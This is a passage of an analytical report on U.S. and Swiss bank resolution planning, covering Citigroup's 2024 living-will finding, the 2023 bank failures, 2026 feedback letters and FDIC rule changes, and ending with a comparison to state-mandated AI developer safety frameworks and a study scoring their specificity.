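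The agencies found that Citigroup's forecasting tools could not take in updated scenarios and assumptions. Its data were unreliable, and the extra checks meant to compensate did not work well enough. As a result, its estimates of the capital and liquidity its subsidiaries would need were "materially inaccurate". The bank also couldn't show the wind-down separately for each trading partner.

These errors could make a trigger useless even if it is specific and the directors follow it exactly. To use invented numbers, suppose the subsidiaries would need $60 billion after the filing, but the bank's model gives an estimate of $45 billion. If the directors must meet to consider bankruptcy when liquid assets fall to 1.2 times the estimate, they will meet at $54 billion, when the group is already $6 billion short.

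#### Why the agencies disagreed

The agencies agreed on the facts. The FDIC considered the weakness a deficiency because of its "magnitude and impact", and found that the plan as a whole failed the legal test. The Federal Reserve Board considered it a shortcoming, but did not explain its reasons in the letter to Citigroup.

The FDIC's board was divided. Its vice chairman voted against finding a deficiency because, he explained in *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill* (Hill, 2024), the underlying problems were old and already the subject of several enforcement actions. Citigroup's management had made them a priority and was partway through a multiyear program. He would have supported finding a shortcoming instead.

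His argument about whether more pressure would help is reasonable. A bank can't rebuild its data systems in 90 days, and a deficiency finding might have led to penalties for work already under way. The agencies had been patient with JPMorgan's unfinished work in 2016 for a similar reason.

But Hill's argument does not address whether the plan would have worked if Citigroup had failed that year, which is what the definition of a deficiency concerns. A strategy that depends on giving subsidiaries enough money is seriously weakened if the bank cannot calculate how much they need. The FDIC therefore had the better case under that definition. The agencies could have dealt with the timing separately, because the rule lets them jointly allow more than 90 days for a revised plan.

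#### What followed from the split

The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024) explains that the weakness legally counted as a shortcoming because the agencies disagreed. The FDIC's finding therefore had no more legal effect than its rejection of eleven plans in 2014. Citigroup did not have to resubmit its plan and faced no restrictions under Section 165(d).

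If the agencies had jointly found a deficiency, Citigroup would normally have had to file a revised plan by mid-September 2024. Instead, it had to send them a list of the main steps and a timetable by 1 September, and had until July 2025 to show that it had finished the work.

The agencies also did not raise the unresolved 2022 shortcoming to a deficiency, although they wrote that they had "significant concerns" about how long Citigroup would take to fix its data.

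The agencies were stricter about proof. Citigroup had to report on its own tests and provide independent confirmation that it had finished the repairs, that its controls worked as designed, and that its derivatives results and the estimates based on them were reliable. The agencies also thought Citigroup should send regular progress reports to them and to its directors, identifying any missed or extended deadlines.

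Asking for independent confirmation was sensible, since Citigroup's own checks had missed the errors. The letter does not say whether the confirmation had to come from an outside firm or could come from the bank's own auditors, who would know the systems better but work for the company they were assessing. In 2026 the agencies found that Citigroup had fixed the derivatives problems.

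## The bank failures of 2023 and the evidence on whether plans work

Pressing banks for more specific plans could improve the documents, lead banks to change their structure and move their money, and reduce the damage if a bank failed. The record of the eight large American banks gives good evidence of the first effect and some evidence of the second. JPMorgan, for example, rewrote its sale options in detail, and also merged companies and moved cash. The plans exist to reduce the damage from a failure, but that effect is untested because none of the eight banks has failed since the agencies sent their letters in 2016.

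The closest evidence on whether resolution plans work comes from the spring of 2023. In less than two months, three large American banks failed and the Swiss government arranged a rescue of Credit Suisse.

### A different rule for insured banks

The American banks were Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, and none was covered by a Section 165(d) plan. SVB's parent company was exempt because Congress and the regulators loosened the rules in 2018 and 2019. Under the old rules, it would have had to file a plan from July 2019, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. Signature and First Republic had no parent holding company, as the American Banker opinion piece *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise* points out, so a rule about holding companies did not apply to them.

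They did fall under a separate FDIC rule, in force since 2012, for insured banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In a Section 165(d) plan, a company explains how the whole group could go through bankruptcy without public support. When an insured bank fails, the FDIC takes it over and sells it or winds it down outside ordinary bankruptcy, so a plan under the separate rule mainly gives the FDIC the information it needs to do that. The largest banking groups have to write both kinds of plan.

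In November 2018 the FDIC suspended the separate rule while it considered changes. It resumed the requirement in January 2021, but only for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Later that year it switched to requiring plans every three years, with less content in each. Without the suspension, SVB and First Republic would probably have filed plans in 2019 and Signature in 2021, according to *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024), a report by the FDIC's Office of Inspector General.

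| Bank | Assets at failure | Date of failure | Plan under the FDIC's rule | Final preparation time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVB | $209 billion | 10 March 2023 | First plan, filed December 2022, still under review | 1 day | Bridge bank, then sale to First Citizens |
| Signature | $110 billion | 12 March 2023 | None; first plan due June 2023 | 2 days | Bridge bank, then sale to Flagstar |
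| First Republic | $229 billion | 1 May 2023 | Third plan, filed December 2022, still under review | 4 days | Immediate sale to JPMorgan Chase |

SVB's plan described the bank as it stood at the end of 2021, so it was more than 14 months out of date when the bank failed. FDIC staff told GAO (2023) that the plan did not list potential buyers for the whole bank or for parts of it. They also said it did not detail how the bank would communicate in a crisis, how much cash it would need or where the cash would come from. The agencies had found much the same faults in the big banks' plans years earlier. SVB had never received feedback on a plan, because this was its first.

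### How the FDIC used the plans

The FDIC hardly used SVB's plan. One of its divisions reviews the largest banks' plans, and another has long experience of closing failed banks. The second division got access to SVB's plan on 9 March, the day before the bank failed. Its staff later said they would have known more about the people, technology and operations of SVB and Signature if they had seen the planning documents earlier. Some of them had been able to read First Republic's plan in advance, though.

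The FDIC's own preparations had gaps too. At the end of February 2023, 28 of the 97 posts in the branch responsible for resolution planning were vacant. The FDIC's draft instructions for closing a large regional bank still had 35 unresolved items that staff had marked high priority. The agency had proposed a full simulation involving a bridge bank but had not yet run one across the divisions that would have to work together.

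The FDIC's timetable for the failure of a large regional bank was also wrong, even though it specified stages and numbers of days. It allowed up to 90 days for the final preparations, after months of closer monitoring. The FDIC had put SVB and Signature on a watch list about eleven months before they failed, but both skipped the closer monitoring and went straight to the last stage. A senior official had warned in November 2022 that a large regional bank would probably fail quickly, from a lack of cash.

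That November, FDIC staff also discussed how they would resolve Signature. They concluded that they would probably liquidate it, because so many of its deposits were uninsured. Four months later, the FDIC instead moved all the deposits into a bridge bank and sold most of them to Flagstar.

### Would better plans have prevented the rescue?

The government protected every depositor at SVB and Signature, including those with balances above the insurance limit. To do so it needed a "systemic risk exception", because the FDIC must normally choose the method that costs the deposit insurance fund least. The FDIC's 2024 revision of its rule, *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions with $100 Billion or More*, explains that this requirement is a problem at a bank with few insured deposits, because protecting only those deposits is likely to be cheaper than protecting all of them.

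Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 billion, of which $10 billion is insured, and its assets will sell for $90 billion. Insured and uninsured deposits rank equally, so each group can recover 90 percent. If the FDIC protects only the insured depositors, the fund loses $1 billion. If it protects all depositors, the fund loses $10 billion. Under the normal rule, the FDIC can protect the uninsured depositors only if a buyer will pay enough for the bank as a going concern to close the $9 billion gap.

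The FDIC began marketing SVB on Saturday evening and wanted bids by Sunday afternoon. It received one valid bid, which failed the least-cost test. Two others were invalid because the bidders' boards hadn't approved them, and they would have failed the test anyway. By then some companies had been unable to pay their staff, and others had sold their claims on uninsured deposits for 90 cents on the dollar. The Treasury approved an exception to the test on Sunday evening. The Federal Reserve also opened an emergency lending program, which had about $79 billion outstanding by 5 April.

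A better plan from SVB would have helped, though perhaps not enough. The plan's most obvious fault was that it didn't list potential buyers, but the FDIC drew up its own list of 24 on the day the bank failed, according to GAO's timeline. Bidders' lack of time and information was a bigger problem. The FDIC says it lacked important planning information when it marketed both SVB and Signature. That is plausible, although the agency was defending a stricter rule when it said so. Delay did harm even after the banks had failed, because customers kept withdrawing deposits from the bridge banks, as Hill later pointed out.

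First Republic's failure went more smoothly. JPMorgan took on all its deposits the day the bank closed, and the Treasury did not need to invoke the exception. First Republic's plan may have helped. It was the most mature of the three, and FDIC officials told the inspector general that SVB's immature plan had made that bank harder to resolve. But First Republic also stayed open for seven weeks after its depositors began to flee, which gave the FDIC and potential buyers much longer to prepare. A comparison of only two banks cannot separate these explanations.

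The sale made JPMorgan, already the country's largest bank, even larger, a drawback that doesn't appear in the FDIC's accounts. If JPMorgan itself failed, no other bank could buy it over a weekend.

### Simple numbers that might have mattered more

A trigger based on SVB's main capital ratio would not have gone off in time. The ratio was 12.1 percent at the end of 2022, well above the required minimum, and would still have been 10.4 percent if the bank had counted the losses on the bonds it held for possible sale. GAO had warned in 2011 that capital is a lagging sign of trouble and recommended that regulators consider other triggers for early action. The agencies' 2016 instructions to JPMorgan therefore look sensible, because they also required triggers based on liquidity and market conditions.

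Liquidity gave a better warning. Large banks must meet this standard:

liquidity coverage ratio = easily sold assets ÷ net cash outflow in a 30-day crisis ≥ 100 percent

SVB was exempt from the liquidity coverage ratio requirement. The Federal Reserve calculated that SVB's ratio would have been about 83 percent in February 2023, so the bank would have needed roughly $14 billion more in liquid assets to comply. Nobody knows whether that would have saved it, and SVB might have run itself differently from the start if it had been subject to the standard. Still, a shortfall against a fixed number is easier to spot and act on than a weak passage in a plan.

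Signature's case is closer to that of the living wills. In 2019 FDIC examiners told the bank's board to fix its planning for a shortage of cash. The issue was still open when the bank failed almost four years later, and the FDIC had taken no enforcement action in that time. FDIC staff told GAO that the bank's managers would report a problem as fixed, and examiners would then test it and find that it wasn't. This was ordinary supervision and not a review of a resolution plan, but Signature knew what the regulators wanted, as Wells Fargo had, and unlike Wells Fargo it faced no deadline with a penalty attached.

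### Credit Suisse, a global bank with a plan

The American failures mostly show what happens when planning is late or incomplete. Credit Suisse is a much better test of whether resolution planning works, because it was one of the first eleven banks to file a living will in the United States and had also spent years preparing under Swiss rules.

Those rules call for three plans. In a recovery plan, the bank explains how it would save itself. An emergency plan covers the services that Switzerland depends on, such as payments and deposits. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, writes the third, a resolution plan for the whole group. Credit Suisse's resolution plan used a version of single point of entry in which FINMA, instead of a bankruptcy court, would impose losses at the parent company. FINMA would cancel shares and turn bonds into new shares so that the subsidiaries could stay open with fresh capital.

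Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reports that Credit Suisse had earned full marks from FINMA for its resolution planning months before the rescue. The assessment came out in April, after the rescue, but covered the period before it.

FINMA (2023) blamed repeated scandals, management errors and a poorly executed strategy for destroying confidence in Credit Suisse. Clients withdrew so much money that by mid-March the bank was at risk of immediate insolvency. Over one weekend the government used emergency powers to push through a takeover by UBS, a rival bank, and promised billions in public money to cover some of UBS's possible losses. It did not use the resolution plan.

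The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that she had little choice given the possible economic damage, and that she was not willing to let Switzerland be the first country to try closing a global bank (BusinessLIVE, *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes*, 2023). Her reasoning would apply to any country facing its first case. Some country has to go first, but a minister who has a willing buyer will usually prefer a sale.

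People disagree about whether the plan would have worked. The Financial Stability Board, an international group of central bankers, regulators and finance officials, concluded that resolution could have worked, though it would probably still have needed public money. The Board defended the takeover but found that the authorities had an alternative, as finews.asia's *FSB* also reports. The Board wrote the international standards for this kind of planning, so it was partly judging its own work.

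Swiss reviewers were less sure. The government's Expert Group on Banking Stability called it an open question whether the plan could have worked, or whether the authorities had judged it unrealistic or too risky. A parliamentary inquiry, quoted by the economist Niepelt, found that the rules focused too heavily on Switzerland, especially in emergency planning, and that a global bank's plan had to account for its links abroad. According to the Swiss Bankers Association's *Credit Suisse* (2023), two Swiss expert reports found the capital and liquidity rules effective but were more critical of the resolution measures.

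FINMA's chief executive said that the restructuring and emergency plans had given the authorities options that "simply did not exist ten years ago", as Swissinfo reports. But FINMA also admitted that some measures in the recovery plan, which it had reviewed and approved, could not be carried out as planned during the crisis (Global Relay's *Swiss regulator calls for more powers after Credit Suisse collapse*). This does not directly contradict the full marks, which were for resolution planning, but it shows that a regulator can approve measures that a bank can't carry out under pressure. Citigroup's derivatives test showed this on a smaller scale the following year.

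The plan probably could have been carried out, but not in the way intended under American law, because even the Financial Stability Board expected Credit Suisse to need public money. The plan also failed in a more basic way, because the people who had to choose it did not trust it enough. Regulators can order a bank to fix its liquidity model, but they have no similar way to make a finance minister confident in a plan during a crisis.

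The Swiss authorities may not be able to arrange a domestic takeover next time. UBS is now the country's only global bank, and it has no domestic rival of similar size that could take it over.

### What investors seem to believe

Another approach is to look at what investors charge a bank for funding. If they expect the government to rescue the bank, they will accept a lower return, which amounts to a subsidy. If living wills make a rescue less likely, the subsidy should shrink and the bank's funding should cost more.

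Cetorelli and Traina (2018), in *Resolving “Too Big to Fail”*, tested this at the New York Fed with a method called synthetic control. For a bank covered by the rule, the researcher builds a comparison from a weighted mix of others that are not covered, choosing the weights so that the mix matches the bank's history before the rule. The estimated effect is the gap that opens up afterward:

effect = bank's actual cost of capital − cost of capital of the comparison mix

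Economists found that living wills raised a bank's annual cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points, or 10 percent of total funding costs. A bank with $1 trillion of funding would pay about $2.2 billion more each year. The economists roughly calculated that the subsidy to all the affected banks fell by $42 billion a year.

Two further results support this interpretation. The effect was larger at banks that had posed more risk to the financial system before the rule, the ones investors would most have expected the government to save. The cost of deposits did not change measurably. Deposit insurance protects most small savers whether or not there is a bailout, so a change in that cost would have suggested another cause.

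The effect came mainly from the cost of equity, which is harder to interpret. Bailouts usually help a bank's lenders more than its shareholders, so one might have expected the cost of debt to change most. But shareholders did benefit from some of the 2008 rescues, and may have expected to benefit again.

A bigger problem is that the same banks faced other new rules in those years, including higher capital and liquidity requirements. The comparison mix accounts for changes that affected everyone, but not for changes aimed at the largest banks. In his own summary of the study, Cetorelli (2018) refers to "living wills and the associated regulations". The 22 basis points are therefore best read as the effect of a package that included living wills.

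The study also measures investors' beliefs about bailouts, which can be wrong. In March 2023, uninsured depositors at SVB ran because they expected losses, and the government then protected them in full. The study doesn't compare vague plans with specific ones either. April 2016 would suit that question better, because on one day the agencies rejected five plans, did not reject three others, and published their reasons. A study could compare the two groups' share and bond prices around that date. Even then, a rejected bank's shares might fall because investors expected the fixes to be expensive, and that wouldn't show whether the bank had become easier to wind down.

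### Why the big banks' own record can't settle it

The eight banks that received letters in 2016 have all survived, but that is weak evidence for their plans, because banks were already building up capital and cash before the letters arrived. Nobody has had the chance to see whether the plans would work.

It is also hard, even in principle, to separate the effect of the plans from the effect of the resources. Some of the most precise orders in the 2016 letters specified how much cash a parent company needed and where it had to be. A bank that obeyed them ended up with both a better plan and a stronger balance sheet. If one of the eight now failed without causing a panic, it would be difficult to tell how much was due to its playbooks and how much to the money.

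## 2025 and 2026: no deficiencies found, and proposals for shorter plans

On 22 May 2026 the agencies announced that they had found no deficiencies or shortcomings in the plans that the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign banks had filed in July 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026). They also decided that Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase had fixed the derivatives weaknesses in their 2023 plans. In each previous round since 2016, the agencies had found a shortcoming in the plan of at least one of the eight American banks.

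The finding of no deficiencies is less informative for the foreign banks. The Federal Reserve's *Agency Feedback Letters for 2026* (2026) lists a single template letter for 53 of them, so the agencies evidently had little to say about each one, whereas the eight American banks each got their own letter.

### What Citigroup had to show

Citigroup's letter is the most useful of the eight, because the bank had failed its derivatives test two years earlier and the FDIC had wanted to reject its plan. In 2024 the Federal Reserve and FDIC had asked for independent confirmation of the repairs without specifying who should provide it. In 2026 they accepted the account in the plan, together with reports from Citigroup's risk management and internal audit departments, which are part of the bank but separate from the people who built the new systems (Federal Reserve 2026).

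Citigroup's repairs match the faults the agencies had found. It built a new forecasting system that produces financial statements for each material entity and daily reports throughout the resolution. It also centralized its data, added quality checks, and can now change the scenario and the assumptions, which its tools couldn't do in 2024.

The agencies did not mention repeating the "fast run" and "slow run" that had exposed the problem, but they may have, since their staff tested some of the bank's abilities during the review. They were also vague about what Citigroup did to show that it could break down its derivatives by trading partner. They wrote that it had addressed the point by "representing the ability" to do this, which could mean a demonstration or just a statement.

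In another exercise, which they described more fully, the agencies asked Citigroup to suppose that its subsidiaries needed more money after the bankruptcy filing than the intermediate holding company had. The bank had to find the money, send it to the right subsidiaries and explain the shortfall to its managers and directors. Its options included selling assets faster, delaying payments that could wait, and borrowing from the discount window, the Federal Reserve's standing loan facility for banks. The agencies were satisfied. Citigroup had known since 2024 that they would ask about this kind of shortfall, but it still had to adapt its strategy during the review.

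Citigroup also listed the approvals it would need from foreign authorities, with timelines and obstacles. The agencies, which had asked banks for much the same thing in 2013, praised its "considerable effort". The research should save time in a crisis, but foreign regulators could still refuse to cooperate.

When the agencies reported "no shortcomings" in May 2026, they meant no new ones. Citigroup still has the shortcoming in data management that they found in its 2021 plan. A bank is supposed to address a shortcoming by its next plan, and Citigroup has filed two since then. The agencies now expect the shortcoming to remain until the bank fixes the problems behind the Federal Reserve's 2020 enforcement order.

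### The change in tone since 2016

In 2016 the agencies told JPMorgan which tables to fill in, what start date to use and how long its derivatives wind-down could last. Ten years later they "encourage" Citigroup to keep improving its self-testing and its plans for a shortfall, but set no new tasks with deadlines.

Part of the difference is that the agencies had jointly rejected JPMorgan's plan but not Citigroup's. Citigroup's 2024 letter is a fairer comparison, since the agencies did not jointly reject that plan either. But in 2024 they gave the bank about ten weeks to send a timetable for its repairs and a date for finishing them, so they still required much less of it in 2026.

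The law firm Moore & Van Allen's *A lighter supervisory touch but not a lower bar* points out that the agencies still focused on whether banks could carry out their plans, but left each bank to work out how to improve. Leaving this to the bank makes sense once it has fixed its main weakness, but would have worked badly in 2014, when banks and regulators had different ideas of what a simpler legal structure meant.

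### American Express: doubts without a label

The agencies published letters to 15 more banks, five American and ten foreign, on 29 September 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations*, 2026). The banks had filed their plans by 1 October 2025, so the letters came two days before the agencies' 12-month limit.

American Express's public *Resolution Plan* (2025) describes a preferred strategy and several alternatives, all intended to work without extraordinary government support. In a separate letter to the company, the agencies cited "significant uncertainty" and doubted that the plan was feasible, but they found no formal deficiency in it or in the other 14 plans (Sanneh, 2026, *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*).

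The agencies also did not call the problem a shortcoming. That is harder to explain, because a shortcoming is defined as a weakness that raises questions about a plan's feasibility. But the rule doesn't require them to use the label whenever it fits.

Jonathan Gould, who sits on the FDIC's board as head of the OCC, voted against the letter. According to *OCC Comptroller Gould Votes Against Resolution Plan Feedback for American Express* (2026), he objected that the agencies had told the company to address significant concerns without detailing them or explaining what would happen if it didn't. They could still take harsher action over its next plan. The safest response for American Express might be a large restructuring, which Gould considered costly and inappropriate.

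If his description is right, the agencies have repeated a mistake from their early years, when one bank told GAO that it did not know what they wanted. Informal feedback also influences banks more than its status implies. In 2024 the agencies treated Citigroup's inability to break down its derivatives by trading partner as "additional feedback", separate from the shortcoming, and the bank fixed the problem anyway.

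A finding milder than a shortcoming can be useful because it lets the agencies raise a doubt before they are sure how serious it is. American Express is on a three-year cycle, so it has until 2028 to respond. But a warning is much more useful if the company knows what to change.

Gould also argued that the agencies need not send a company like American Express feedback unrelated to financial stability, though he accepted that the law requires them to collect and review its plan because of its size. His argument applies to half of the statutory test, since the rule defines an "orderly" resolution partly by its effect on financial stability. The other half is whether the plan is credible, and a plan can lack credibility even if the company's collapse would hurt nobody else.

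### Gould's case against the process

Gould had abstained in May, although he found that month's letters "relatively benign". Explaining his abstention, Gould (2026) called the process seriously flawed and "extralegal". The agencies had introduced costly capital and liquidity requirements through feedback letters and guidance, without first asking for comments, and had then kept adding more. Banks at first had to plan, then to prove that they could carry out the plan, and since 2024 they have also had to run an "assurance framework" to check that proof.

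He also doubts that the work is worth the cost, because the failure of a giant bank will "almost certainly not" follow its plan. He wants the agencies to reconsider their guidance and collect plans much less often. He suggested every five or ten years (Roland, 2026, *US regulators should ease banks' 'living will' requirements, OCC's Gould says*). He would also exempt companies with less than $250 billion in assets, some of which the joint rule still covers.

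The agencies have a partial answer on legality. In the Citigroup letter, they cite sections of the joint rule as the basis for both assurance and planning for shortfalls, and that rule went through public comment. But a general duty in a rule doesn't require a bank to build a framework with the five elements the agencies listed in 2024. Gould is right that they could have asked for comments on that framework, particularly as they wanted the same one from all eight banks.

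Gould's argument about unpredictable failures is weaker. If a failure won't follow the plan, a bank needs to be able to change its forecasts quickly, and the agencies discovered only through testing that Citigroup couldn't. On a ten-year cycle starting in 2021, they might not have run that test until 2031. Adding requirements can't remove the risk of surprises, as Gould would reply, but it can reduce that risk, so it is more useful to ask whether each requirement achieves enough to justify its cost.

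### Hill's case for data over narrative

Travis Hill, who voted against finding a deficiency at Citigroup in 2024, is now the FDIC's chairman. He also wants to cut requirements, but his main concern is what the FDIC needs to sell a failed bank quickly. This concern comes mostly from the bank failures of 2023.

In *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, a speech to European regulators, Hill (2025) argued that a weekend sale is usually the best outcome when a large regional bank fails, and that the FDIC should also be ready to run the bank briefly if no buyer appears. Both require current information about how the bank operates, and a long account of a hypothetical failure helps little with either.

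Hill's example is the list of key employees that an insured bank must include in its plan. The FDIC needs to know whom to talk to when the bank fails, but the list may be out of date by then. It is more useful if the bank can produce an accurate list on the day.

Potential buyers told the FDIC much the same. They wanted well-organized data rooms with internal risk reports and recent figures on the bank's cash. Buyers who can't see this information offer less to allow for hidden problems, and the deposit insurance fund bears the cost.

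The FDIC has also had to improve its own tools. It may have only a weekend to sell a bank, but its old model for comparing bids often took staff days to run, while the new one takes hours.

In April 2025 the FDIC stopped applying several parts of its rule for insured banks. The banks no longer had to build their plans around a bridge bank or produce large amounts of what Hill calls "speculative" analysis. The FDIC also waived the rule's credibility standard, which he considers "highly subjective". Large companies had made a similar complaint to GAO about the Section 165(d) standard, but the FDIC can't waive that standard because Congress wrote it into law.

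The events of 2023 support Hill's view of regional banks, because SVB's bidders were short of time and information.

His argument is less convincing for the eight largest banks. Their triggers depend on forecasts of a hypothetical failure, so removing the speculative analysis would leave their directors with no basis for deciding when to file for bankruptcy. A weekend sale is also a poor fallback for a bank the size of JPMorgan. Hill's proposals so far concern insured banks, but in May he said the FDIC expected to work with the Federal Reserve on "reconsidering elements" of the Section 165(d) process (Hill, in *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters*).

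### The proposal of June 2026

On 25 June 2026 the FDIC proposed to amend its separate rule for insured banks. The proposal would leave Section 165(d) and the joint rule alone, so the eight largest banks would still have to file living wills. The main changes are these:

- Banks with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets would no longer file, as Freshfields' *FDIC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Bank Resolution Planning Requirements* (2026) explains. The FDIC would also index the threshold, so it could rise over time.
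- The FDIC would drop more than half of the content requirements and the filings that banks make between full submissions, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026).
- Banks would have longer between submissions.
- The waivers of April 2025 would become part of the rule.

The FDIC would keep the operational information it needs to run or sell a failed bank. Some of the remaining questions cover digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies.

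A companion proposal offers banks a reward for being ready. Insured banks pay the FDIC an annual fee based on their size and risk. Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report (June 2026)* (2026) describes a discount for large banks that choose to take part. They would save 0.5 basis points (0.005 percent) for passing a test of their data room, and the same again for giving the FDIC temporary access to certain suppliers and internal systems. For a bank that pays the fee on $200 billion, the full discount would be:

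$200 billion × 0.01 percent = $20 million a year

This might achieve more than a written promise to have a data room ready, because the bank has to pass a test to get the discount. But a bank could decide that the discount isn't worth the effort, and the banks least prepared for failure may be the ones that don't take the test.

The public had until 31 August to comment. Under the proposal, banks would first file at least 270 days after the final rule takes effect (KPMG, 2026). Even if the rule took effect on 1 January 2027, the first filings would not be due until late September. The FDIC has meanwhile excused all banks covered by the current rule from their October filings.

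### The argument over the proposal

Much of the argument against these cuts comes from the FDIC itself, which cited the information it had lacked at SVB and Signature when it tightened the rule in 2024. The pause in filing also carries a known risk, because the 2018 suspension delayed SVB's first plan until shortly before the bank failed.

Hill has a reasonable reply. In 2024 he voted against the stricter rule because he thought it went far beyond the lessons of 2023, one of which was the need to set up data rooms quickly (Hill (2024), in *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill on the Final Rule*). His proposal concentrates on the kind of information those data rooms need. Some banks also filed under the lighter requirements in July 2025, so the FDIC starts this pause with fairly recent plans.

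The higher threshold would not have excluded any of the three banks that failed in 2023. But if the index raised the threshold by a little more than 10 percent, a bank the size of Signature would no longer have to file.

Gould voted for the proposal but criticized it for doing too little. He argued that the FDIC should spend its resources on its own ability to handle failures and stop trying to "outsource" that work to banks (Gould (2026), in *Full Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould*). He also questioned the need to ask about digital assets, and wanted the FDIC to change its structure and staffing so that officials would have less incentive to expand the exercise again.

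The FDIC's vacancies and unfinished instructions in 2023 support his first point. But however well the FDIC prepares, it needs information that only the bank has, so improving the agency can't fully replace requirements for banks.

### Why the agencies found nothing wrong

Better preparation explains part of the May result. Citigroup replaced the forecasting tools that had failed, and the agencies found that the other three banks had also fixed their derivatives weaknesses. Since 2017, banks have usually fixed a shortcoming by their next plan.

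The agencies also had less to review in 2025, because the eight banks filed the shorter, targeted plans. In the previous targeted round, in 2021, the agencies found a shortcoming at only one bank, while in the full plans of 2023 they found shortcomings at four. The drop from four banks in 2023 to none in 2025 is therefore less surprising than it looks.

The strongest evidence for a lower standard comes from outside the eight banks. The agencies doubted the feasibility of American Express's plan but did not call the problem a shortcoming, although it seems to meet their definition. They have also let Citigroup's data problem stay open through two more plans without raising it to a deficiency. That patience began in 2024, before Hill became chairman, so the change of leadership can't fully explain it.

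Regulators' changed view of what plans are for clearly shaped the rule for insured banks, where the FDIC has dropped the credibility standard and wants usable data. That change explains less about the May letters. Gould abstained because the agencies had not yet reformed the Section 165(d) process. They were also still testing whether Citigroup could handle a shortage of money.

The eight largest banks probably got a clean result mainly because they had made real repairs and the agencies' review was narrower. The American Express letter suggests that the agencies have also become more reluctant to use their formal labels. This should be easier to judge in 2027, when the eight banks are due to file full plans and the agencies expect to run more tests at Citigroup.

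## 2023 to 2026: AI safety frameworks and the power to reject them

Bank regulators can still reject a resolution plan they don't find credible, though they have lately been reluctant to. California, New York and Illinois now require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, but none of their laws expressly lets an official reject an inadequate framework and order a new one. All three states can seek a fine from a developer that publishes no framework or violates its own. It is much less clear what they can do about a framework too vague to work.

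### From voluntary documents to legal duties

Developers at first wrote frameworks voluntarily, as OpenAI did in 2023. In May 2024, 20 leading AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), the think tank CSIS's comparison of rules for the most capable, or "frontier", models. The signatories promised to publish frameworks, and by late 2025 twelve companies had done so, while six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not.

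In 2024, California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed that September. It would have placed duties on developers, the companies supplying their computing power, and auditors, and required a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law.

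The California legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, which it passed a year later. It found that major developers had already made frameworks an "industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently. It therefore made frameworks compulsory for large developers, and New York and Illinois followed. The effect of these laws depends heavily on how much the frameworks commit developers to do.

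### How specific the frameworks are

The most detailed evidence comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from practices in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 percent, if the framework did not mention it, to 100 percent for exemplary treatment. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

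The criteria fall into four areas with equal weight:

overall score = (identifying risks + analyzing risks + treating risks + governance) ÷ 4

Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent in these areas, so its overall score was 34 percent, the highest of the twelve. OpenAI scored 33 percent, Google DeepMind 20 percent, xAI 16 percent and Cohere 8 percent, the lowest. The median was 18 percent.

The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best treatment of each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks:

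| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A typical developer could therefore triple its score by adopting provisions that already exist in other frameworks. The gap is largest in governance, such as who makes decisions and who audits them. The best existing provisions score lowest on risk analysis, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to do it well for AI. A regulator would find it easier to require a named decision-maker than to set an exact capability threshold.

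Vague wording accounts for some of the low scores. The researchers gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will", and found that most companies used discretionary language about important steps such as pausing development. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. JPMorgan's 2015 plan similarly put off dealing with obstacles to a sale until "the time of the transaction".

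The study's ideal is a pair of linked thresholds, much like a bank's triggers. If a measure of danger reaches one level, a measure of the safeguards must reach another, and the developer pauses if the safeguards fall short. To use invented numbers, a developer might promise not to release a model that breaks into more than 30 percent of a set of test networks until its safeguards block 99 percent of requests for help with hacking.

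The frameworks the researchers read, all from 2025 or earlier, vary a lot in how close they come to this. Meta's framework aims to prevent, among other outcomes, the "automated end-to-end compromise of a best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment". It gives examples of the protections, such as fully patched software. Two testers could build such a network and would probably agree on whether a model had broken in. By contrast, Google DeepMind's framework contains the phrase "may be updated if deemed necessary", which commits the company to nothing. NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but did not describe a process for finding them.

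Companies can also remove specific text from their frameworks. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, did not. In July 2025, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. This doesn't prove why xAI removed the thresholds, but keeping them would have been awkward.

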